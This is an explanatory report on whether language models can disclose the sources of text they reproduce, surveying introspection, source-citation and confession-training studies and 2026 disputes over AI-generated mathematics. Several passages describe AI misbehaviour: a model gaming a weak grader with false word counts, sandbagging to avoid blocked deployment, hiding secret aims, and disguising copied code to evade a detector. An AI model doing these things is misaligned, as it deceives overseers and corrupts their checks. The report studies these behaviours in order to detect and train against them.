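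Researchers could investigate a false denial by varying the pressure on the model, as the MASK benchmark does, or by changing the internal activity that signals recitation. After the model recites a passage, they would suppress this activity and ask about the source again. They would also induce the activity after the model writes an original passage, then repeat the question. If the answers change with the activity, the model is using it to answer. Otherwise, even its true reports probably come from something else.

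### What models can report about their current state

Experiments on introspection, a model's ability to report on itself, give some idea of whether such a test could succeed. An early paper, *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024), asked models to predict their own behavior. For example, a model had to predict the second letter of the country it would name next if given the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji". GPT-4o's accuracy on types of task left out of its training rose from 32.6% to 49.4% after it was trained on 30,000 examples of its own behavior.

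They then trained Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same examples of Llama's behavior. Llama predicted its own behavior 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o was the stronger model. That suggests Llama had information about itself that the examples didn't contain. But the training didn't help with harder tasks, such as predicting features of a story the model would write.

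In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) changed models' activations and asked the models whether they noticed. To represent a concept such as capital letters, Lindsey recorded a model's activations on text in capitals and subtracted its activations on ordinary text. Lindsey then added the difference to the model's activations during a different task. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the change and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the right strength and layer. In one case, Opus 4.1 reported something related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept.

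Lindsey requires an introspective report to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes. The dependence must also be internal, because a model that infers its state by rereading its own output is only doing what an outsider could do. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state, rather than just output the concept. The experiments give only indirect evidence that models meet this last requirement.

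A second experiment bears more directly on authorship. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's side of a conversation where it made no sense, and the model called it an accident. When Lindsey also added the concept of bread to the model's earlier activations, the model accepted the word as intentional. It apparently checked the word against what it had been about to say.

G. and Lindsey found a similar check in Llama 3.1 70B. They asked it to think of a food, started its answer with "Haggis is", and later asked whether someone else had written the opening. On five such topics, the model gave "yes" a probability of 56% to 99%. They then replaced its stored activations for the original request with those for "Describe haggis", a prompt that fit the opening. The probability of "yes" fell to 16% on one topic and below 1% on the others.

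They also found that models recognize their own text without being asked. Each of five models was more certain of the next token when reading its own answers than when reading another model's. Activations that represent surprise partly explain this effect, but the models didn't use those activations when they reported who wrote a text. A model can therefore have one signal about who wrote a text but base its answer on a different one.

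This kind of self-recognition may even make provenance reports worse. If Llama intends to recite *Harry Potter* and does, the words match its intention, so it can truthfully say that it produced them. It might then answer yes when a user asks "did you write this?", even though Rowling wrote the passage.

### Introspection or inference from the text

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that much apparent introspection is inference from the input. In one earlier experiment, models predicted labels based on how strongly their remembered facts competed with false claims in a prompt. Llama 3 70B scored 46%, while a simple classifier that Singh and colleagues trained only on pairs of names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 50%. The classifier had more examples to learn from, but it had no access to the model's later processing, so the labels must have been partly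 predictable from the words.

They accept that a model can't identify an injected concept from its input, but argue that it may only notice that something is unusual. They tested four open models with prompts that pushed the models toward a concept without directly altering their activations. The models often reported an injection, even when instructed to distinguish a prompt's influence from an injection.

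*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) likewise found that models could detect that a concept had been injected without reliably identifying it, and that they tended to name common, concrete things instead. A model that could detect that it was reciting but couldn't identify the source might similarly name a famous author.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that noticing an unusual internal change is a form of introspection if the report depends on the change internally and isn't a direct translation of it into words. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) adds that a simple push toward answering "yes" can't explain the results. In its experiments, the models made no false reports of injection across a range of prompts. It also reports that detection emerged during chat training, and that weakening the model's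 tendency to refuse improved detection by 53%.

*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to start its answers to 500 questions with randomly chosen words. The model then got better at predicting its first word, although it hadn't been trained to make such predictions. Since the words were random, it couldn't have worked them out from the questions alone. But it may simply have learned to associate each question with a word, which would be fairly shallow self-knowledge.

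The replies make a reasonable case that models have some access to their own states. To test reports about provenance, though, researchers still need the sceptics' control, which is to show the same passages to a second model that didn't write them and ask which are copied. If the second model does as well as the first, the first model's reports may come from recognizing famous text.

### Where the knowledge came from

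These introspection experiments all concern current states, such as what a model is about to say or whether someone has altered its activations, but to name a source, a model needs information about its training. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) looked for a simple form of that information. They replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with invented ones, divided the people into six groups, and trained Llama 3.2 1B on facts about one group at a time.

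Afterwards, a probe could tell people in the first group from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, including people the probe hadn't been trained on. Differences in the model's confidence didn't fully explain this. In a version with two groups, the researchers trained the model to identify which group a name came from. It was correct for 79.8% of the names left out of that training, compared with 50% for guessing. So a model can learn to report something about its own training history that its answers wouldn't otherwise reveal.

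However, the signal mostly reflects how recently and how heavily the model trained on a person. When the model trained on an old group again, that group looked like the newest. The signal was much weaker for individual documents. When both stages covered the same people but contained different questions about them, a probe correctly identified the stage that a question came from only about 60% of the time. After further training on a mixture of all the data, even that signal disappeared.

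Knowing that a passage came from late in training wouldn't give a model the author or title it needs for a provenance report, and would help it distinguish between two candidate sources only if it had trained on them at different times. The model would have to recall the author and title separately, as it might for *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where the training data repeatedly connect the text with Orwell's name. If a poem appeared only once in the training data, without a byline, the model may have no name to recall.

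## Training models to disclose their sources

A developer can add a source name to every document before training. The model then has a name to recall, but it may still not disclose the source when it copies. Researchers have worked on these problems separately, with some training models to name the document that supports a fact and others training models to report things they did wrong. None of the studies described here trained or tested a model on reporting that it had copied a source's wording or structure.

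### An identifier in every document

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues began this line of work in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024). They continued training TinyLlama, an open model with only 1.1 billion weights, on 100,000 short documents about invented people. Each document contained facts from two to four biographies, and each fact appeared in only one document. A document's identifier joined the first three letters of each surname in it, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh". They then fine-tuned the model to answer questions and add the identifier of the supporting document. They used examples from half of the documents for fine-tuning and tested the model on questions about the other half.

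How well the model cited documents depended heavily on where the identifier appeared. When it appeared once, at the start or end of a document, the model could hardly cite the test documents. Khalifa and colleagues think the model had linked the identifier to the whole document rather than to individual facts. When the identifier appeared after every sentence, the model's first choice of document was right for 47.3% of the test questions it answered correctly. But repeating the identifier increased the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose.

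A third arrangement was a compromise. The identifier appeared once, at the end, and the model learned to follow its answer with the rest of the document until it reached the identifier. This makes answers longer, but it would suit a provenance report, because a model that is already reciting a document could simply carry on to the name at the end. (In a novel, the name would have to appear more than once.)

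The model also had to be trained on each document several times, with the sentences in a different order each time. Copying the facts into other documents improved its answers but not its citations. Replacing the surname-based identifiers with random eight-digit ones lowered the score from 47.3% to 39.8%, so the surnames helped somewhat. But when two questions concerned different people with the same surname, the model's top ten choices for each barely overlapped, so it wasn't just building an identifier from the surname in the question.

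Khalifa and colleagues allowed the model to output only identifiers that existed. This prevents the model from inventing sources, but it also means the model always names one.

### Teaching titles and facts in both directions

In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried the idea on real documents. They used two open Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion weights, and about 390 million tokens of Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and invented documents newer than the models. Each document's title was its identifier, and a language model renamed any documents that shared a title.

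Appending the title to the text did little, so the researchers had other language models write two kinds of extra training text. Forward text teaches the model to go from a title to its facts. If the ferryman story were titled "The Two Ledgers", the forward text would include a question about what the ferryman in "The Two Ledgers" burned every spring, followed by the answer. Backward text teaches the model to go from a fact to its title. It would include a broader question, such as how characters in fiction falsify their accounts, and an answer drawn from several documents, with a title after each claim. The extra text came to 2.75 billion tokens, about seven times the size of the original collection.

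The table gives citation precision and recall, in percent. Precision is the share of citations that support the claim, and recall is the share of claims that the citations fully support. For questions with a single expected source, precision is instead the share of citations that match that source, and recall is how often the source appears. Neither measures how often a model reports that it copied.

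| Model and training | Wikipedia | Web pages | Scientific papers | Invented documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, citation examples only | 20.0 / 21.2 | 5.9 / 6.4 | 0.6 / 0.8 | 0.9 / 1.3 |
| 7B, titles appended | 24.1 / 24.2 | 8.9 / 9.0 | 2.4 / 2.4 | 2.4 / 2.5 |
| 7B, titles and extra text | 30.9 / 31.1 | 29.3 / 29.5 | 32.6 / 33.6 | 24.4 / 25.7 |
| 3B, citation examples only | 3.7 / 4.1 | 0.6 / 0.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.2 / 0.2 |
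| 3B, titles appended | 17.1 / 17.4 | 7.1 / 7.2 | 1.1 / 1.6 | 1.8 / 2.4 |
| 3B, titles and extra text | 23.9 / 24.2 | 19.7 / 19.8 | 20.0 / 23.0 | 10.5 / 15.8 |

With the extra text, roughly a quarter to a third of the 7B model's citations were correct, and a 14B model reached 31% to 41%. GPT-4.1, given only three examples, answered far more questions correctly, but its citation precision was 23% on Wikipedia and zero on web pages and papers. Its task was harder because the researchers couldn't restrict it to real titles. The untrained models probably did relatively well on Wikipedia because its titles are often just the name of the thing being asked about.

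The trained models may also have guessed titles, so Huang and colleagues ranked all 6,822 titles in one collection by their similarity to each question and answer. The correct title came 208th on average. Precision was 56% for the titles that were easiest to guess and 40% for the hardest, so guessing explains only part of the result.

The wrong citations could easily mislead a reader. When asked about Boston's digital divide, the model cited "Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure", which sounds relevant but doesn't support the answer. When asked why online communities decline, it gave a reasonable answer but repeatedly cited a document about the far right in Canada. These errors are harder to catch than invented titles, which a search would expose immediately, because the reader has to open the document to discover that it doesn't contain the claim.

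Even a correct citation only shows that the document supports the fact. The model might have learned the fact somewhere else, particularly if it's in Wikipedia. The invented documents are a better test of where the model learned a fact, but the 7B model answered 24.2% of the questions about them correctly without training on them, compared with 31.9% after the full training. Many of its correct answers could therefore have come from general knowledge or guessing.

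One of their side experiments is more relevant to copied text. They trained 7B models only on the invented documents, gave them different amounts of a document, and had them rank the possible titles. The table shows how often the models ranked the right title first.

| What the model received | Titles appended | Titles appended, more repetition | Titles and extra text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole document | 27.0% | 74.6% | 95.2% |
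| Part of the document | 5.8% | 10.6% | 72.8% |
| A question and the model's own answer | 7.8% | 6.0% | 54.2% |

A model with the right training can often name the source of a verbatim excerpt, and it does this better than it names the source of a fact. Repeating the same documents helped a lot when the model received the whole text, only slightly when it received part of it, and not at all when it had to cite a source for its own answer. The excerpt result is the most encouraging one here for provenance reports, although the researchers supplied the excerpts rather than having the model reproduce them. Every excerpt had a title in the collection, so the experiment didn't test how often the model would attach a title to original writing.

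Applying the full method to a large model would be expensive. For OLMo 2 32B, it would add about 32 trillion tokens of text, seven times the 4.6 trillion used to train the model. Khalifa and colleagues suggest restricting source training to reliable documents such as Wikipedia. For provenance, starting with books, songs and licensed code would make more sense, because their authors have the most reason to want credit.

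### Tags for whole datasets

Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, use much coarser labels. Their aim is to help developers find out which dataset taught a model some unwanted behavior, so each dataset gets one tag. The model trains on two versions of every example. One is the ordinary question and answer. In the other, a debug marker comes before the question and the dataset's tag comes after the answer. The total loss is

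loss = (loss on the ordinary version) + *β* × (loss on the tagged version)

where *β* sets how much the tags count. After training, the model adds a tag only when the developer includes the marker.

They tested this on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B with five datasets covering invented authors, medical advice, common misconceptions, unsafe requests and hazardous knowledge. On questions held out from training, the models gave the right tag 95.9% and 95.7% of the time on average. A separate classifier with about 1 billion weights, which was given only the finished answers, scored 98.0% and 98.6%. The datasets cover such different subjects that they are easy to tell apart by reading, and the models may have chosen their tags in the same way.

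Mo and colleagues argue that the tags reflect more than surface wording. When they turned two of the datasets into multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers, DebugLM stayed accurate, while methods that compare answers with the training text became much less accurate. But DebugLM still had access to the question, and the other methods had only the letter. When they reworded the questions about invented authors, DebugLM tagged all of them correctly. All of these questions had the same correct tag, though, so a model that recognized only their general subject would also have scored 100%.

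DebugLM also beat the methods it was compared with when the tags were finer, with 199 for the invented authors and 14 for kinds of unsafe content. The author tags are less useful for provenance than they sound, because they identify the author a question is about, not whoever wrote the text. For answers that drew on two sources, both correct tags appeared somewhere in ten attempts 99.6% of the time with Llama, though this measure doesn't penalize wrong tags that also appear.

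A more basic problem is that the model never trained on the held-out questions, so a correct tag can only mean that a question resembles a dataset, not that the answer reproduces something in it. There was also no tag for "none of these", so false admissions weren't measured. Like the two earlier methods, DebugLM has to be part of training, and Mo and colleagues don't know whether it would scale to millions of overlapping sources.

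### Rewarding a confession

A model that can identify its source still needs an incentive to disclose it. If the same reward scores both the answer and the admission, admitting a fault may lower the score for the answer, so the model may get a higher reward by hiding the fault.

OpenAI tried to remove this conflict by training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty and completeness. That score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats doesn't lose any reward by admitting it.

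The tests covered failures to follow instructions, hallucinations, scheming, and "hacking", in which a model exploits a flaw in how a task is graded. The model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of answers. OpenAI reports that nearly all of these missed confessions came from real confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't noticed. It gives no average rate of false admissions.

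In one experiment, the model had to write sentences of set lengths while a weak model graded both the answers and the confessions. The grader was bad at counting, and the model learned to put "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have twelve words. The grader caught fewer and fewer of these errors, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model reported nearly every failure.

Barak and colleagues attribute this to how easy it is to check a true confession. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a task honestly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so cheating earns more reward. If a false confession also has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, a true one earns more as long as the grader accepts it more than half the time, which is likely if the model can point to the sentence with the wrong number of words.

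The argument partly applies to copying. A grader can easily check an admission that names the source by comparing the two texts. But a model can't find a poet's name by rereading the poem it recited, the way it can find a miscount by rereading its answer. The kind of ignorance behind OpenAI's few missed confessions could therefore be common when models report their sources.

In January 2026, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say that it had failed an objective rather than say it was unsure. Confessions in other cases were mostly right already and changed little. Results on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) appeared to get worse, but most of those cases were borderline. The model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it was trying to stay under a score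 that would block its deployment. A provenance report could be similarly incomplete if the model admitted that a function resembled existing code but didn't say that it had recited that code.

They also warn that a model may confess honestly only to what the developer asks about. A request for a bedtime story doesn't normally include an instruction to credit sources, so a complete confession about that request could omit that the story was someone else's. A developer would have to add crediting sources to the list of objectives.

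OpenAI's grader didn't require advance information about whether the model had broken an instruction, so confession training is easy to apply to many tasks. It wouldn't work as well for copying, because a grader without access to the sources couldn't distinguish a true claim of originality from a false one.

### Learning to admit mistakes

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, used a simpler method without reward. They wrote 385 school-level questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and made a short conversation for each answer, 770 in all. In each conversation, the assistant gives the answer, the user asks if it was true, and the assistant replies honestly. They trained GPT-4.1 on both the answers and the replies, so it learned to make mistakes as well as to admit them.

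They tested the trained model on tasks whose instructions gave it an aim and told it to keep that aim secret. In one task it had to book flights only with American Airlines, however expensive, and in another it had to share a user's location with an outside email address. When questioned afterwards, the original GPT-4.1 always denied having such an aim, for an F1 score of 0. The trained model scored 0.98. It falsely admitted to a secret aim 0% to 1% of the time, which implies that it still denied a real one roughly 3% to 4% of the time. When a user's instruction conflicted with the developer's, the trained model followed the developer 61% of the time, down from 72%.

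Training the model to admit wrong answers to school questions also led it to reveal a secret aim, which is striking because the two tasks are quite different. But the aim was in the model's instructions, so the model could look it up. Revealing it resembles disclosing text that a user pasted in, and gives only indirect evidence about disclosing text recalled from the weights.

Two of their other experiments matter for anyone designing provenance training. In one, the model trained only on the admissions, with the wrong answers already filled in, and then revealed no details of its secret aims. Training it to admit mistakes worked much better when the mistakes were its own.

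The second used questions so hard that GPT-4.1 got them wrong ten times out of ten, usually with the same wrong answer. The improvement in honesty mostly disappeared when training taught the model to call the correct answer true, but largely survived when training taught it to call its usual wrong answer true, as it apparently believed. Labels that are correct but contradict the model's beliefs may therefore teach it little about honesty. Labels from a clone detector could easily contradict them, because they record matches with a source regardless of the model's beliefs.

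### A training run with clone-detector labels

Clone detectors, which match code even after someone renames or edits parts of it, could supply the labels for a training run on copied code. None of these studies tried this, so the numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose a developer has an open code model and a searchable index of its training data. The run has five steps:

1. Give a frozen copy of the model the openings of many functions and store the code it writes.
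2. Compare each result with the index. Label it a copy if the similarity is at least 0.70, the threshold Colombo and colleagues used, and original if the similarity is below 0.45 and a second kind of detector finds nothing either. Discard everything in between, along with code that most programmers would write the same way.
3. Show the model each piece of code as its own earlier answer. Ask for the probability, *p*, that it reproduces an existing source, and for the name of the source.
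4. Reward the report with 1 − (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 for a copy and 0 for an original.
5. Use this reward to adjust only how the model writes reports, not how it writes code.

The last step can't separate the two completely, because the same weights write both. Training the reports could still change the code somewhat.

The reward also has to cover evasion. As Anthropic points out, a lie detector scores only assertions, and a model can conceal a lot without asserting anything false. The developer could score silence as if the model had given a zero probability that the output is a copy, and "I can't tell" as if it had given a probability equal to the share of copies in the set.

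Suppose the set contains 1,000 functions, 200 of them copies. A model that always reports a 20% chance that a function is a copy earns an average reward of 0.84. A more useful model reports 80% for 200 functions, of which 160 are copies, and 5% for the other 800, of which 40 are copies. It earns an average of 0.93.

### Rewording to stay under the threshold

Many developers would want the model to copy less as well as admit more of its copying, and might reduce the reward for the code whenever the detector finds a match. The model can then get a higher reward by disguising its copies. For example, replacing a loop with a call to `sum` is enough to bring a short function's JPlag score to zero.

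If the model disguises 150 of the 200 copies, calls those original, and admits to the other 50, the detector finds only the 50 it admitted to. Its measured recall is then 100%, although its true recall is 25%. The reward doesn't reflect this difference, because the detector labels the disguised copies "original" and the model's false reports about them count as true.

A model could change the detector's labels by rewording its code. To prevent this, the developer can keep the detector out of the reward for the code and train the model to report sources using code it wrote before the training run began. If the developer wants less copying, filtering the finished output or removing some duplicates from the training data would be safer than adding the detector to the reward.

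Work on lie detectors offers some support for this. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that training a model against a lie detector reduced deception under three conditions: the detector catches most lies, the model learns from stored responses instead of new ones, and a strong penalty keeps it close to its original behavior. Otherwise the model may learn to evade the detector. The analogy is loose, since a reworded function isn't a lie, but a model can similarly search for whatever the detector misses. Storing the model's own outputs also fits the finding by Li and colleagues that models learn more from admitting their own mistakes.

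To test for rewording, the developer could write functions that each have an odd but harmless feature, such as processing a list of books from last to first, and plant a random half of them in the training data before the run. The other half would serve as controls. If the odd features appear as often after the run as before, while the similarity scores and admissions both fall, the model has learned to disguise its copies. If the features disappear too, it may be copying less.

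### Admitting everything

A developer who worries most about false denials might penalize them more heavily. Suppose a false denial loses ten points and a false admission loses one. The model then scores best by admitting copying whenever it estimates the chance is above 1/11, or about 9%. A model that cannot tell which functions are copies would put the chance at 20% for each and admit to copying all 1,000. That gives perfect recall, but only 20% of the admissions are true. If the model also admitted to everything in ordinary use, where perhaps 2% of the code is copied, only 2% of its admissions would be true.

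The squared reward in step 4 avoids this. Answering 100% every time would earn only 0.2, compared with 0.84 for always answering 20%. The developer can also check the source the model names, and give no extra credit for an admission if the named code doesn't match. This would stop a model from earning that credit with vague admissions.

The probabilities still need correcting for ordinary use, because the training set contains ten times as many copies. If the error rates stay the same,

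new odds = old odds × (0.02/0.98) / (0.20/0.80)

An answer of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, which the correction reduces to about 0.33 to 1, or a probability of about 25%. A user shown the uncorrected 80% would be far too ready to accuse the model of copying.

To test for this, the developer can use the model's completions of code published after the training cutoff as controls, excluding any that match the training data. If the model reports copying about as often for these controls as for known copies, it has learned to report copying whether or not it occurred.

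### Learning which topics get flagged

A model can also do well by learning what kind of code the detector usually flags. Suppose half of the functions are standard exercises, of which 36% are copies, and half are written for one company's software, of which 4% are copies. A model that answers 36% for every exercise and 4% for everything else earns 0.866, compared with 0.84 for always answering 20%, and its probabilities are accurate on average. But it gives a copied exercise and an original one the same probability, so it can't help a programmer who needs to know which exercises are copied.

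To remove this shortcut, the developer can give the model the same opening many times, keep one completion that is a copy and one that is original, and train on the pair. Both completions have the same topic, so the model can't use the topic to tell which one is a copy. Copies make up half of this training set, so the correction for ordinary use has to start from a copying rate of 50%. Some openings will produce only copies or only originals, and the developer has to leave those out.

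The simplest test is to show the model new pairs on topics left out of training and see how often it gives the copy the higher probability. A model that relies only on topic will be right half the time. The developer should also give the pairs to a classifier that sees only the code, like the one that slightly outscored DebugLM, and to a larger model with a well-written prompt. In some of Anthropic's tests of lie detectors, larger models with no special training often beat detectors fine-tuned for the task. If either the classifier or the larger model does as well as the trained model, the trained model's reports probably add nothing to what an outsider could work out by reading the code.

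### If the model has nothing to report

All of these remedies assume that the model has some information that distinguishes copied text from original text. It might have an internal signal that it is reciting but not report it, in which case training on labels could teach it to do so. Krasheninnikov and colleagues did something similar when they trained a model to identify which of two stages of training a name came from. If the model has no such information, the labels can only teach it to guess, and many of them will contradict what it represents as true.

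A developer could therefore start with copies that the model already recognizes when asked neutrally, so that the label matches the model's belief. For other code, it would make sense to teach the model the source first, by repeating the author and licence throughout each file and adding questions that link the code to its author. The developer could check that the model can name the source of an excerpt, then reward it for naming the source after it copies. None of these studies combined the two methods, so it's unclear how far a habit of disclosure learned on easy cases would extend to code that the model only partly recognizes.

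## Judging disputes over borrowed ideas in mathematics and research

When a model reproduces an idea in different words, a text search won't find the source, and a clone detector may not either. If the training data are also not public, someone who knows the field has to recognize the idea and find where it appeared before.

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 researchers in natural language processing to presume that 50 research documents written by language models were plagiarized and to search for the sources. Thirty-six of the documents were proposals newly generated by Claude 3.5 Sonnet on topics the experts knew well. The other 14 were examples that two earlier projects had chosen to show off their AI-generated research.

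A score of 5 meant that the method matched one or two earlier papers step for step. A score of 4 meant that much of it came from two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the supposed sources' authors, who confirmed a 4 or 5 for 12 documents (24%), including five of the 14 showcase examples. They lowered the scores of six others to 2 or 3, so they rejected a third of the high scores they checked, even though they had some interest in getting the credit. Another six documents had high scores that nobody could confirm, and counting those would bring the total to 36%.

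One of the confirmed cases, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", follows an earlier paper on measuring a model's uncertainty. Each part of its method has a counterpart in that paper, but the proposal uses new terms, such as "resonance graph" for what the paper calls a weighted adjacency matrix. Reviewers in the project that produced the proposal did not notice the overlap, probably because they were rating its novelty and not looking for a source.

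The study didn't include human-written proposals, so it can't show whether people borrow less when equally suspicious experts read their work. It also can't show that the borrowed ideas came from the models' weights. The software behind the new proposals searches for related papers before it suggests anything, so some of the ideas may have been copied from those papers.

Gupta and Pruthi also tested automated detectors. They had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals, then measured how often two models caught the copying:

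| What the detector could use | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The source paper itself | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| A search of Semantic Scholar, a database of papers | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| Only its own memory | 1.3% | 32.7% |

OpenScholar, a search tool that covers 45 million papers, and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 proposals researchers gave them. The models were fairly good at recognizing a disguised copy when shown its source, but much worse at finding the source. GPT-4o may have scored better from memory only because it had written the disguises. Every proposal in this test was a copy, so the percentages don't measure false alarms.

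### The ten results of August 2026

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal version of its Astra model had solved or made substantial progress on ten long-standing problems. With the announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, it published a paper of the same name containing the proofs, and *How the Ideas Came Together*, an account of how the model had arrived at them.

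One result concerns sphere packing, the problem of how densely equal balls can fill a space of *d* dimensions. A method developed by Gorbachev, Cohn and Elkies turns any suitable function *f* into a limit on the density:

density ≤ (volume of a ball of radius ½) × *f*(0) / *f̂*(0)

Here *f* must be zero or negative at every distance of 1 or more, and its Fourier transform *f̂* must never be negative. OpenAI's model worked out that the best such limit in high dimensions shrinks roughly as 2<sup>−0.6044*d*</sup>, which improves on an exponent of 0.5991 from 1978.

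According to OpenAI's account, the model first tried general inequalities. They showed that a certain radius had to be at least about 0.28√*d*, but the proof needed about 0.32√*d*. The model then switched to the Mellin transform, which for a function *g* of the distance *r* is

*M<sub>g</sub>*(*z*) = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> *g*(*r*) *r*<sup>*z*−1</sup> d*r*

This turns the Fourier transform into a reflection, *z* → *d* − *z*, multiplied by a known factor:

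*M<sub>ĝ</sub>*(*z*) = π<sup>*d*/2−*z*</sup> · Γ(*z*/2) / Γ((*d*−*z*)/2) · *M<sub>g</sub>*(*d*−*z*)

The rest of the argument uses the reflection to show that very little of the function can lie near the origin, which gives the larger radius.

The mathematician Stephen Miller (not the judge in *Doe v. GitHub*) objected two days later in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?* (2026). Miller wrote that OpenAI presented the Mellin step as its first innovation, although it was already in Section 5 of *Some properties of optimal functions for sphere packing*, a 2016 paper by Miller and Henry Cohn that OpenAI didn't cite. A Google search for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform" had returned the paper as the first result. Miller was sure that the model had trained on it, and asked what else could explain the similarity.

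The two works use the same transform on the same kind of function, but for different purposes. Cohn and Miller studied the best functions in dimensions 8 and 24, and their Section 5 examines values of the transform with unexplained patterns of rational numbers. OpenAI's proof covers every suitable function as the dimension grows. The reflection formula is older than either work, and OpenAI's paper credits it to standard references. So another possible explanation for the similarity is that the Mellin transform is a well-known tool for simplifying this kind of Fourier transform.

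How much a match says about derivation depends on how likely it was without the source:

odds of derivation after the match = odds before × P(match if derived) / P(match if independent)

Suppose half of the specialists who hadn't read the 2016 paper would try a Mellin transform on this problem. Finding one in the proof could then at most double the odds that the idea came from that paper. If only one specialist in a thousand would make the same choice, the match could multiply the odds by up to 1,000. So an unusual mistake or a pointless detour that appears in both works is better evidence of borrowing than a sensible method.

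Miller has shown that the earlier paper exists and was easy to find. That justifies the complaint about the missing citation, since mathematicians should cite relevant earlier work even if they didn't learn the idea from it. But his evidence doesn't show that the model took the idea from the paper. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the proof depends on an argument from 2016, but the transform is only one of several steps.

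OpenAI's account can't settle this either. An AI model wrote it after reading the original chains of thought and the finished papers, so it's a reconstruction. The chains of thought themselves could be more informative, for example if the model named Cohn and Miller in them. But if the model only wrote "try a Mellin transform", neither they nor OpenAI's account could show which part of its training the idea came from.

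### Credit for the non-sofic group

Another of the ten results answers a question in group theory. A group is sofic if permutations of finite sets can approximate its multiplication as closely as one likes. The model constructed the first known group without this property.

Its proof relies on two earlier papers about expanders, networks whose parts are all well connected to each other. In 2016, Gábor Kun showed that finite approximations of certain groups break up into many expanders. In 2019, Kun and Andreas Thom showed that an approximation consisting of a single expander puts strong restrictions on any group that commutes with the group being approximated. Combining the two results required a way to get from many expanders to one. The Alfréd Rényi Institute of Mathematics, where Kun works, says that the proof depends crucially on his results and that the AI's contribution was a new method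 for this step. Thom called the argument creative and elementary.

OpenAI's account credits both papers and explains the gap between them, but the announcement was less careful. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, quotes the announcement's original claim that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Readers would naturally conclude that the field had been stuck, but the papers from 2016 and 2019 show that it hadn't. One could still defend the wording, because nobody had yet found a non-sofic group.

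Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge who made this criticism to Scientific American, thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas correctly in the paper, and blamed the company's publicity for the exaggeration. This account fits the published documents better than Miller's charge of deliberate and systematic disregard for other people's work, at least for this result.

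OpenAI removed the claim about a decade without progress. It told Scientific American that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper. By August 16, Miller hadn't received a reply.

### Private work in September

Kun, Thom, Cohn and Miller had all published the work in question. In September, mathematicians began asking about work they had shared only with OpenAI's products.

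Thom and a colleague in Dresden had spent months using ChatGPT to work on matching expanders and on extensions of the paper with Kun. According to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026), Thom emailed two OpenAI researchers soon after the August announcement to ask whether those chats had entered the training data and whether the system could access them while it worked on the proof. One of the researchers replied in one line that this did not happen. Thom later called the reply dishonest, arguing that it dealt only with direct access.

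On June 29, Thom had turned off the setting that lets OpenAI train on chats, but that doesn't cover earlier conversations. Thom was surprised that the model had followed the approach from the work with Kun when most researchers favoured a different one. The published papers could explain that choice. A better test would compare the model's proof with anything specific in the chats that wasn't in the papers, especially an idea for getting from many expanders to one. An unpublished idea that appeared in both the chats and the proof would need an explanation, but work on the same gap wouldn't, because anyone who read the two papers together could notice it.

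The larger dispute became public on September 7, the day before OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the prize problem is whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's system proved that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

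Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, had been working on closely related problems. According to Willison's (2026) summary in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, they had worked for almost a year with Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had a breakthrough on August 15. On September 7, they published a proof of breakdown for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Buckmaster said in a statement that day that OpenAI had started its own effort after information about theirs reached the company.

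OpenAI says it started on September 1 after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. It only later realized that the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. Its agents found the Navier–Stokes proof on September 5, before the pair had published anything. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

The suspicion in both disputes combines three questions: whether people or agents at OpenAI read the private work, whether the model trained on it, and whether it affected the proof. OpenAI answered some of them:

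| Question | Buckmaster and Alpöge | Thom |
|---|---|---|
| Did researchers or agents read the private work? | No | No, in a private one-line reply |
| Did the model train on it? | At first, couldn't rule it out. Then no, for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months | Disputed: Thom says the reply avoided the question |
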